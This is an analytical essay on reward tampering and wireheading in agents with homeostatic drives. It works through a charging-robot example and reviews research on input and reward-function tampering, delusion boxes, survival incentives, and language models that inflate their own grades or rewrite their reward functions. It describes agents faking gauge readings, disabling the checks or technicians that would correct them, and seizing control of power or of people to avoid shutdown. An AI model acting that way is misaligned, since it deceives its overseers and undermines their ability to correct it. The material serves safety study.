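Even a fast correction can favor the wrong action. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, a lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the researchers induced a salt deficiency, both groups pressed the now-disconnected lever more than they would have otherwise, but the rats whose lever had opened the salt door pressed it no more than the others. Byrnes's explanation is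 that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which made them eager to do something, and pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do.

A machine could adapt the way the salt rats did. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 model of learning in the brain, keeps a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights them by current need. It can reproduce the salt result, which ordinary reward learning can't because the rats had never experienced the salt as rewarding. A robot could likewise store separate predictions that blue docks add 20 points of charge and that they warm it by 5 degrees. If it were suddenly in danger of overheating, it would stop seeking blue docks without having to visit one first.

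This helps when the robot's needs change, but not when one of its concepts splits. "Blue docks add 20 points" is still a claim about blue docks, and it is false of terminals. Similarly, a salt-deprived rat would presumably also have rushed to an identical lever that had never been followed by salt.

### When a stable drive is enough

A stable drive can keep learned goals in line with it if the agent keeps learning and gets frequent, accurate feedback. A robot that docks ten times a day will soon correct what it has learned about terminals. Older goals take longer to correct. In rats trained for longer to press a lever for food pellets, a brief taste of the pellets on a full stomach no longer reduced pressing, but more of the same experience did. With enough repetition, pressing can also become a habit that the rat performs without thinking about the food.

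The feedback also has to be independent of the prediction it is meant to correct. Byrnes gives the example of a fear of spiders. If the mere thought of a spider makes your heart race, then your heart races at every harmless spider too, and you may see thousands without learning that they are harmless. A drive computed from a gauge avoids this problem, but one computed from the robot's own expectations might not.

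Long plans are more dangerous because the feedback comes at the end. Suppose the robot is at 50 and sets off for a blue device in a distant annex, a trip that uses 45 points. The device turns out to be a terminal. The reading is now 5, so the drive has risen from 900 to 5,625 and the robot's reward is −4,725. The reward is accurate and the robot will have learned a lot from it, but 5 points aren't enough for the trip back.

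The same problem can arise without a delay when an act is irreversible. If the robot manages the building's equipment and wants more blue docks, it might replace its few expensive chargers with many cheap terminals, and it would get the first bad reading only after the chargers were gone.

Once training ends, the drive no longer corrects the learned goals. The simulated animals that kept collecting blue balls had an accurate drive, but their network was frozen. An AI developer might deliberately freeze an agent's goals to stop them from drifting, while letting its world model keep learning. Byrnes compares this to building on shifting sand, because the concepts that the goals refer to will keep changing. When people meet a case that their ideas of right and wrong don't cover, they think it over and check how they feel about it. An agent with frozen goals has no such feelings to consult. A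 commenter under his post thought this was too pessimistic, since models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes thinks such cases aren't really unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

An agent might also stop the learning that changes its goals. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. A capable agent could likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals, or edit its own learning rate. Either method would protect outdated goals just as effectively as good ones.

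More learning isn't always safer, either. Credit assignment keeps shifting an agent's goals towards whatever earns reward, including ways of exploiting mistakes in how the reward works. A robot that learns from every reading will eventually stop seeking terminals, but if it ever overwrites its gauge and collects 900 points, it will also learn from that reward.

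## Does grounding goals in internal signals invite tampering?

The stability argument depends on a fixed circuit that computes the drive from the reading and from nothing else, so a new theory of charging can't change the score. But "nothing else" also leaves out how the reading came about. If two situations s₁ and s₂ produce the same reading o, then

D(o(s₁)) = D(o(s₂))

A robot whose battery really holds 80 and a robot that has written 80 into its gauge's memory both have a drive of zero. The drive, D, depends only on the gauge reading, so it is unaffected by a new theory of the world or by whether the reading is faked. No formula for D can keep the first property without the second.

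Designers could add a sensor for the current in the charging cable and have the circuit reward a rise in the gauge only when current is flowing. The robot would then have to fake both readings to get reward by tampering. But this check assumes that charging always sends current through the cable. When floor coils replace the docks, the robot can charge from 50 to 70 with no current in the cable, and the circuit gives it 0 where it should give 800. Any check that separates earned readings from unearned ones has to assume something about how a robot normally earns them, and that assumption can go out of date.

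### What the charging robot stands to gain

In the original example, the robot had a reason to prefer the fake only because the fake scored 900 and the dock 800. If the two had scored the same, it would have had no reason to prefer the fake.

This advantage disappears if the false reading doesn't last. Suppose the gauge measures the battery again one step after the robot overwrites the reading. The reading drops back to 50, and the robot loses the 900 it gained. Each step's delay cuts a reward by a tenth, as before, so the loss counts as 810 and the trick is worth 900 − 810 = 90. A robot that repeats the trick every time the gauge recovers collects about 474 in total, less than the 800 from one visit to the dock.

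If each overwrite lasts six steps, though, repeating it is worth about 808. If the robot cuts the wire between battery and gauge, so that 80 stays in memory, it keeps the full 900. A robot that plans for reward therefore has a reason to disable whatever would restore the true reading, such as a wire, a self-test or a technician.

All this assumes that the robot chooses between plans by comparing the reward it expects from each. A robot that heads for docks because doing so was rewarded in the past doesn't make that comparison, even if it could work out that overwriting would bring more reward.

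### Tampering with the function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) classifies tampering by its target. A reward function is typically a computer program that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. In reward function tampering, the agent changes this program or the feedback that trains it. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might forge an update that always gives it the maximum reward. In input tampering, the agent instead corrupts the information the program receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

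In the charging robot, the gauge reading is the input, and the squared distance from 80 is the function. Sensor tampering is therefore a kind of input tampering. The robot could also earn the same 900 in other ways:

| What the robot does | True charge | Reading | Setpoint | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| writes 80 into the gauge's memory | 50 | 80 | 80 | input tampering |
| changes the setpoint in the drive's code to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | reward function tampering |
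| drains 30 units from another robot's battery | 80 | 80 | 80 | neither |

The last row is what Everitt and colleagues would call gaming. The gauge and the code both work as intended, but the designers forgot to rule out theft, so even a perfectly protected sensor wouldn't prevent it.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* classifies its need-resetting button as input tampering because the button changes the needs that the reward function reads, not the function itself. Those needs exist only as numbers in a program, so there is no physical quantity, such as a battery's true charge, to check the reset values against. Pressing the button still meets Everitt and colleagues' definition, under which an agent tampers with an input if it pushes the relationship between that input and the facts relevant to its task outside the intended range. Here the relevant facts are events that should relieve a need, such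 as picking up a key, and the button relieves the need without them.

Everitt and colleagues identify possible motives for tampering by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it can do so and the change would raise the reward it observes. One chain of arrows runs from the robot's action through its true charge to the gauge reading and then the reward. Another runs through the gauge itself instead of the true charge, and designers would like to remove this one. A chain is necessary for a motive but doesn't prove that one exists.

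They also point out that an agent has a reason not to tamper with its inputs if it plans with the same observations that determine its reward, because faking them would deprive it of information. A robot that overwrites its only gauge can no longer detect when it needs to charge. But the stability argument works best with a drive circuit outside the learned network, and such a circuit may well have its own copy of the reading. The robot could then fake that copy and keep planning with the original. So the separation that protects the drive from retraining may also make tampering easier.

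### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what very capable agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They considered four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they value:

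| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reward-seeking | a high number on its reward channel | yes, to set the number to its maximum |
| goal-seeking | observations showing that it has reached a goal | yes, to produce those observations |
| prediction-seeking | predicting its next input correctly | yes, to make its inputs predictable |
| knowledge-seeking | inputs that rule out possible worlds | not consistently |

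The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it learns nothing about the world outside from the output of a program it wrote itself. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the world outside. The reward-seeking agent can alter the reward and leave the rest of its input untouched, much as the charging robot could fake only the copy of the reading that goes to its drive.

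Ring and Orseau also calculate how confident the reward-seeking agent must be that the box exists before it tries to use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box.

- Trying to use the box earns 1 if the box exists, so it is worth at least P.
- Ignoring the box earns r̄ if the box exists, and at the very most 1 if it doesn't. So it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − r̄).

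Trying is certainly better once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At P = 0.7, trying to use the box is worth at least 0.7 and ignoring it is worth at most 0.65. The threshold is higher for an agent that already expects more reward, reaching 0.91 at an average reward of 0.9.

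These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. A real agent would probably switch sooner. If it would get 0.5 there too, ignoring the box is worth 0.5, and the agent switches as soon as P passes 0.5.

An agent whose drive is defined over a reading resembles the reward-seeking agent, because both value a number that reaches them through a channel. The reward-seeking agent's thresholds don't transfer directly, because homeostatic reward is given only for improvement, which caps the reward an agent can get by tampering.

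### Agents that can die

Using the box carried no risk for these agents, because nothing could destroy them. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They also added a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The paper compares the survival agent with the reward-seeking agent in a simple case. The reward-seeking agent's code can either stay the same or turn into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. While its code is intact, the agent can fake its reward and still receive true information about the world. Its best plan is to set the reward to 1 permanently, which gives it 1 at every step while its code survives and 0 afterward. The survival agent scores itself in exactly the same way, so the two agents behave alike. The reward-seeking agent then pursues the task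 its reward was for only where the task helps it survive.

Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect learning agents to eventually behave similarly. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as rigorous theorems.

The survival agent mostly avoids letting the box interfere with its senses, because it needs to know about threats to its code and the box can't provide that information. The exception is a world that rewrites the code of any agent that doesn't use the box. The survival agent may also stop exploring. If it becomes confident enough that some action would delete it for one step, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action has become safe.

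This may not support Man and Damasio's hope for machines with a goal of self-preservation, even though such a machine should have reason to keep its sensors accurate. The survival agent's score depends on its actual code, and in Ring and Orseau's model the agent receives that code by a route that bypasses the box. A robot has to learn about its charge or damage from sensors. If the box could alter those sensors' reports too, an agent that scored itself by the reports would be in the same position as the reward-seeking agent.

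Homeostatic reward doesn't automatically make a robot value staying switched on, either. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent gets 1 for every step it survives. The charging robot gets 900 for overwriting its gauge, then 0 while the reading stays at 80. It would also get 0 if its battery ran out, so it loses no reward by letting that happen unless the designers penalize shutdown or add a task that gives reward at every step, as Candia-Rivera's formula allows.

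A robot with such a task has more to protect. Byrnes argues that this makes wireheading dangerous as well as unhelpful. A capable agent that considers tampering would expect people to notice, switch it off and repair it, so it might plan to take control of its power supply, or of the people, first. It can make this plan before it starts to tamper, unlike someone already on a drug binge, who is in no state to plan.

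### Would an agent with learned goals want to tamper?

AIXI and its relatives rank plans by the reward they predict. An agent with learned goals, as Byrnes describes it, ranks plans by the values it has learned, which can differ from the reward it predicts. The charging robot may predict that overwriting its gauge would yield a reward of 900. But if it has only received reward at docks, credit assignment has attached a value of 800 to "dock" and none to "overwrite the gauge", so the robot goes to the dock.

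Byrnes distinguishes between a weak and a strong desire to wirehead, either of which such an agent might have. With a weak desire, the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, while with a strong desire it would do anything to get it. He roughly compares the weak desire to wanting to feel good, which nearly everyone does while also caring about other things.

According to Byrnes, an agent can want reward for its own sake only if its world model includes a concept of its reward and credit assignment has attached value to that concept. The weak desire is hard to avoid, presumably because a concept of reward predicts reward so well. But Byrnes considers the strong desire trivial to avoid, because credit assignment only needs to have attached value to something else once.

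This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition of a strong desire is demanding. Suppose a robot values overwriting its gauge at 900 and everything else at 1. Its desire counts as weak because it still cares about other things, but it would tamper at almost every opportunity. Byrnes also mentions that an agent with a weak desire might modify itself to have a strong one.

Better learning doesn't solve the problem, because a robot whose learned values matched its reward perfectly would value overwriting at 900 and do it. But if its values didn't follow the reward at all, the robot couldn't learn from the drive to look for docks. Byrnes calls this a Catch-22, since designers want the learned values to follow the reward closely, but not too closely.

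Learned goals also protect an agent only until it experiences tampering. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current. The rats did so compulsively, and according to Everitt and colleagues, they even forgot to eat and sleep. The rats wanted the current only after they had felt it, as Byrnes's account would predict. Their hunger signals presumably still worked, so a stronger reward from elsewhere can override even an accurate drive.

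*Reward button alignment* makes the same comparison for machines. If programmers connect an AI's reward to a button on the wall, the AI will generally come to want people to press it, much as someone who has had a few doses of an addictive drug wants more. The AI might have no interest in the wire behind the wall, but if it ever got the reward by short-circuiting that wire, it would probably want to do it again.

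*Reward is not the optimization target* also disputes the common expectation that very capable trained agents will pursue reward. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing its task over doing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it would rather get the reward and skip the pizza. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to certain training methods that don't use a world model to plan, so the argument doesn't cover a robot that plans by predicting the results of its actions.

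There is now some evidence that training can push language models towards pursuing reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded one coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed how far the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's.

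This difference grew during training, while the model's tendency to side with one non-grader authority over another changed little. In another test, the model promised not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early in training.

This counts against the hope that learned goals will reliably crowd out an interest in reward. But none of these models tampered with a grader in the experiment, and doing what a grader is expected to approve is quite different from rewriting its verdict. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, also warns against extrapolating between language models and brain-like agents, because their algorithms are profoundly different. This warning applies equally to reassuring results from chatbots.

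### Language models that grade themselves

Developers sometimes train language models on the models' own judgments of their work. If a model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward, the model produces the signal it is rewarded for.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

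| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | no | an outside score |
| Honest | yes | an outside score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, it learned to give itself nearly full marks for worse summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for both in the Control condition.

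In the Honest condition, a model gains nothing by inflating its grades, yet on summaries its average grade was still about 0.55 above its accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, the gap was about 0.92. So more than half of the Selfgrade gap was ordinary overconfidence, and linking grades to reward explains the rest. Africa and Ting measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even a good summary can score far below 1, which makes any generous grade look more inflated than it is.

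The gap was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. It could collect the reward for a high grade and still do the task, whereas the charging robot can't overwrite its gauge and cross the room at the same time.

Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy if it is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most some lower reward. If that lower reward is 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 by replacing one step of tampering with honest work, and it can't make up the loss later because tampering already gives the maximum at every step. Self-grading fits these assumptions well, but a gauge fits them badly because once the robot has set it to 80, setting it to 80 again gives no reward.

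Self-grading is also extremely easy to exploit. The model already has to write a number, and training only has to make high numbers more likely. A robot has to find the right place in memory before it can overwrite its gauge. Language models have rarely altered their reward functions when that took more effort than writing a high grade, and the extra effort may be why. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, but in under 1% of trials. Further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it.

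In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) describe another possible case of input tampering. They put language models in a grid world where an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's average reward, based on what it saw, was 13.26, but its score for tomatoes it had actually watered was 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores were identical. Çağatan and Zhao hadn't told the models what the task was, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5-mini meant to fool anyone.

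A model can also get undeserved reward without tampering with the grade. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems, judge whether their own answers were correct, and train on those judgments. Zhou secretly checked the answers against the real solutions. In the main experiment, the model learned to write wrong answers that looked right, so the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

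This resembles the saccharin problem more than an overwritten gauge, because the judge still assessed how plausible an answer looked. Even when three judges from separate model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones. The inflation came from rewarding the model based on its own judgment. When Zhou rewarded it for matching the real solution instead, its acceptance rate didn't inflate and its accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

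The accuracy of 20% was low partly because Zhou prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. Lower accuracy allows a larger gap between acceptance and accuracy, since the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 84% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 16 points, and the gap was 8.6 points in a test at about that level. Self-grading is therefore most misleading on problems that a model can't yet solve, which is also where developers most need a substitute for correct answers.

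He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards even closer to an internal signal. They rewarded models for being confident, or for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts at a problem. With each method, performance rose at first and then collapsed, because such training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. This helps if the model's confident answers tend to be right and hurts if they don't. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes the same process, in which a confidently wrong model rewards its own mistake and so becomes more likely to repeat it.

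Confidence is one of the internal variables that Kadambi and colleagues suggest for language models. A developer could measure it perfectly and still reward wrong answers, just as the swimmer's accurate carbon dioxide sensors gave no warning about oxygen. However, models that He and colleagues trained on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when the majority answers they were rewarded for were wrong at the start.

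## Do limited drives remove the incentive to tamper?

A bounded goal can be fully met, as hunger is by eating, whereas someone who wants money can nearly always want more. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded goals lower the stakes for an AI agent and so reduce its incentive to take extreme actions. His essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* also argues that a homeostatic goal has an amount that is enough, and that going far beyond it does harm. If this carries over to tampering, an agent can gain only a limited amount by falsifying a gauge, and honest work may well be the better option.

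### Where the limit comes from

Write D_0 for the drive at the start and D_T for the drive after T steps. Each reward is the fall in drive over one step, so the rewards add up to

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D_0 − D_T

The drives in between cancel, as before. A drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D_0. The charging robot starts at 50 with a drive of 900, so it can never collect more than 900, even if it docks a hundred times and overwrites its gauge a hundred times.

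The limit survives discounting. Suppose each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A drive D_t in the middle of the sum now appears as −γ^(t−1)·D_t and +γ^t·D_t, which no longer cancel exactly. They leave −(1 − γ)γ^(t−1)·D_t, and the discounted total is

G = D_0 − (1 − γ)·(D_1 + γD_2 + … + γ^(T−2)·D_T−1) − γ^(T−1)·D_T

Everything after D_0 is subtracted, so G is at most D_0.

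Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot charges honestly from 50 to 80 at 10 points a step. Its drive falls from 900 to 400, 100 and then 0, giving rewards of 500, 300 and 100. Their discounted total is 500 + 270 + 81 = 851. Overwriting the gauge gives the full 900 at once, only 49 more than honest charging. The robot can't get more than 900 by lowering the gauge reading first. If it writes 0 into the gauge and then 80, it loses 5,500 and gains 6,400 a step later, for a discounted total of 260.

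So the limit weakens the incentive to tamper but doesn't remove it, and the incentive is strongest when the robot most needs charge. A robot that starts at 20 has a drive of 3,600. Actually charging to 80 at the same speed is worth about 3,097, so tampering is better by about 503, ten times as much as before.

The limit also holds only if every rise in drive reduces the agent's reward. A reward based on estimates doesn't meet this condition, so the dead dock could keep yielding a reward of 800 per visit.

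### A limited reward that stopped agents learning

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested the hope with agents in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for finishing is nearly 1 for a quick solution and less for a slow one.

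The agents also had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1, which starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Picking up the key reduces the picking-up need to zero, and unlocking the door reduces the opening need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent receives any decrease in the drive as extra reward, added to its reward for the task.

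Metoyer then gave some agents a way to tamper. The grid worlds have a seventh action that normally does nothing, but in these runs it set all three needs to zero. Every agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps. Metoyer repeated each condition 20 times from different random starts and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

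| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

(Normalization is a common adjustment in PPO that rescales the learning signal in each small batch of experience to a standard size.)

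Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

The reward gave the agents no reason to abandon the task. An agent that never finishes gets at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it presses. An agent that presses once and then takes the shortest route in a typical DoorKey layout (17 steps) gets 0.75 for the press and 0.82 for finishing (0.975 discounted at γ = 0.99). Its total is about 1.57, minus a little for needs that grow back on the way.

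Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by searching for the shortest solution and replaying it. In every layout, the best solution that included a press or two was worth at least 1.462. The ideal agent therefore tampers once or twice and still solves the task. It also gains very little by tampering. On a smaller, simplified grid, the reset added 0.012 to the ideal agent's total when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster.

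Metoyer checked the 200 layouts after the experiments had finished. The check assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. But agents with the same restricted view solved most runs when they had no reset, so the limited view can't explain the collapse.

### What random behaviour was already worth

When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents that had the reset, they typically scored about 0.7, less than half the score of the best solutions. Nearly all of that 0.7 came from relieved needs.

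The agents' choices stayed close to random. They didn't press the reset button over and over, the way Olds and Milner's rats pressed their lever. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. With seven actions its maximum is 1.946, and these agents typically scored between 1.84 and 1.94. An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14% of steps. With normalization on, the trained agents pressed it on 6% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% when needs grew faster. Metoyer calls the behaviour wireheading but also suggests a more careful summary, that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted how often it pressed to how fast the needs grew.

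Metoyer's untested explanation is that a random agent already does well. It presses about 91 times in a full episode of DoorKey, so its needs never get far from zero and it collects most of the 0.75. That leaves training little to improve except the timing of presses, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare.

The reward formula suggests a further reason. Without the reset, picking up the key reduces that need from 0.5 to zero and gives a reward of 0.25, which guides the agent towards the door. If the agent last triggered the reset seven steps ago and needs grow by 1/160 a step, the need is only 0.044 and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002, so the reset removes almost all of the drive's guidance.

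That would make the drive useless, and in DoorKey, agents with both the drive and the reset did worse than agents with no drive. With normalization on, agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the drive raised this to 20 of 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1 of 20. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward solved all 20 runs, and agents with the drive and the reset solved none. Metoyer suspects normalization is the cause, because the small, constant rewards for pressing set the scale on which the learner weighs a rare success. The data can't settle this, because without normalization, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey.

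Agents also rarely learned the task and then abandoned it to tamper. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within about the first 30,000 steps. Two of those solved the task. Of the other 77, only seven had partly learned it before getting worse. Most seem to have reached the goal by chance and learned nothing from it.

Proofs about incentives describe an agent that maximizes its reward, so they don't cover this kind of failure. An agent that planned its route would presumably press once, collect its 0.75, and then go for the key.

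### The price of a press

Metoyer next charged the agents for each press, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical episode length | Share of steps spent pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run recovered, although learning was slower than without the reset and agents in seven runs still pressed at least once an episode. On the simplified grid, the ideal agent, which plans perfectly, stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, so 0.1 is roughly nine times the penalty needed to deter it.

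The size of the penalty relative to the drive's reward may explain why recovery came between 0.01 and 0.1. With discounting, pressing at random through a full episode incurs a total penalty of about 0.14 at the 0.01 setting and 1.43 at the 0.1 setting, while the drive can give at most 0.75 in reward. Random behaviour therefore still brings a net gain at 0.01 but a net loss at 0.1, which pushes the learner towards doing something else.

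Metoyer had expected the price of 0.1 to fail, with only about 3 of 20 runs solved. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and nine of the 23 hypotheses were wrong. Several of these concerned a different exploit called farming, in which an agent without the reset repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. A formula for how tempting farming should be failed to predict which agents would farm. Metoyer also thought that agents farmed because they discovered farming before the goal, but starting them near the goal made little difference (10 of 20 runs farmed, against 9 of 20). In KeyCorridor, Metoyer expected 12 of 20 runs to end in farming when needs grew fastest, but none did.

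Farming is still useful for judging the limit. In DoorKey with normalization on, 18 of 20 runs ended in farming when needs grew by 1/30 a step. At a still faster rate, the runs that farmed had an average discounted return of −0.936, because the agent kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. Limiting what an agent can gain does not limit its losses to a similar degree, and PPO settled into behavior with a negative return even without a reset button.

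These results come from two simple tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer kept PPO's settings almost fixed, including its bonus for varied behaviour, which could matter a lot when the agents end up acting almost randomly. Tampering was also unusually easy because the reset was always one action away. The experiments didn't include a battery that runs down while the agent sits satisfied, so they can't show what a robot would do if tampering left it short of real charge.

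### Drugs in a game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce something closer to addiction in an older experiment, described in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). They used the game of Snake, in which a snake eats seeds, grows longer and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives more reward than a seed but makes the snake grow faster.

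In one version of the game, a seed gives a reward of 20 and adds one cell to the snake, while a drug gives 30 and adds four. The grid has 64 cells and the snake starts with four, which leaves room for 60 seeds, for a total reward of 1,200, or 15 drugs, for a total of 450. A snake that always takes the drug gets more reward immediately but less over the whole game. The fifteenth drug gives the same reward as the first, so the limit on homeostatic reward doesn't apply here.

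Behzadan and colleagues count an agent as addicted if it values taking the drug more highly than taking a seed even though the drug leaves it in a worse position. They work out how strong a drug has to be to guarantee this. If a drug pays k times as much as a seed, the condition is

(k − 1)/γ > 60

With their γ of 0.9, the condition requires k to be above 55. They say their strongest drug, with k = 6, meets the condition, but the left-hand side is then only about 5.6. The theory therefore doesn't predict that the drug is addictive, though it could be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

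In the experiments, snakes scored best when the drug gave no reward and didn't make them grow. Snakes rewarded for eating drugs ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. This is weak evidence of addiction. The rewarded snakes were also playing a harder game, because they grew four or eight cells at a time, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that better exploration could help them find a better strategy.

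The definition also has a problem. If an agent's values are accurate and it still rates the drug higher, then the drug does bring more discounted reward. The agent is maximizing what its designers specified, and they could fix the behaviour by discounting future reward less or by making the drug's reward smaller. This explanation doesn't apply to Metoyer's agents, because the reward they were given favoured solving the task.

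### Agents that don't stop at enough

A limited drive limits behaviour only if the agent changes what it does once it has had enough. Pihlakas built a set of grid worlds to test this. In one, an agent loses points when its food level falls below one threshold (too hungry) or rises above another (too full). It can read its food level at every step.

| Agent | Score when more food is always better | Score when food must stay in range |
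| --- | --- | --- |
| random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN (best of three versions) | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| PPO (best of three versions) | 9.46 | −92.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN, another standard learning algorithm, was almost perfect at finding food but no better than random at keeping its food level in range. When the grid layout stayed the same throughout, the best DQN version improved to about −73, which is still very poor. The hand-written rules show that the task is easy. The scores don't show whether the agents overate or starved. Pihlakas ran only one trial of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, compared with 100 trials of each learning algorithm.

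*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models the numbers directly. The model's task is to keep a value near 100 while it drifts randomly up or down by a few units. The model can add to the value, and if the value is too high, it only has to wait. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, mostly managed this well for 100 steps.

The models often failed when they had to keep two such values near their targets. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both values close to target for about 40 steps, then added more and more to one of them and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased the amount it added by five at a time until it was adding over 300 units per step, and the value ended almost 11,000 above its target. The model received a correct score after every step, and the score got worse as the value rose. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like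 LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that models that fail this way usually don't recover.

Nobody knows why it happens. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may start copying the pattern of their own recent actions or fall back on a habit of maximizing. The copying explanation fits the steady increases of five fairly well. They publish selected examples but no overall failure rate, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was.

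Both models are also far behind current ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer language model agents, asked to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits, were good at keeping to that goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often drifted too. This is consistent with models tending to continue patterns in their context. The profit goal had no upper limit, though, so the result doesn't show whether newer models would stop at 100.

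None of these tests gave the agent a way to change its readings, so they aren't direct evidence about tampering. But the hope that limited drives remove the incentive to tamper depends on the agent stopping at the limit, and the tests show that giving an agent a goal with an upper limit doesn't make it stop there.

### Guarding a satisfied reading

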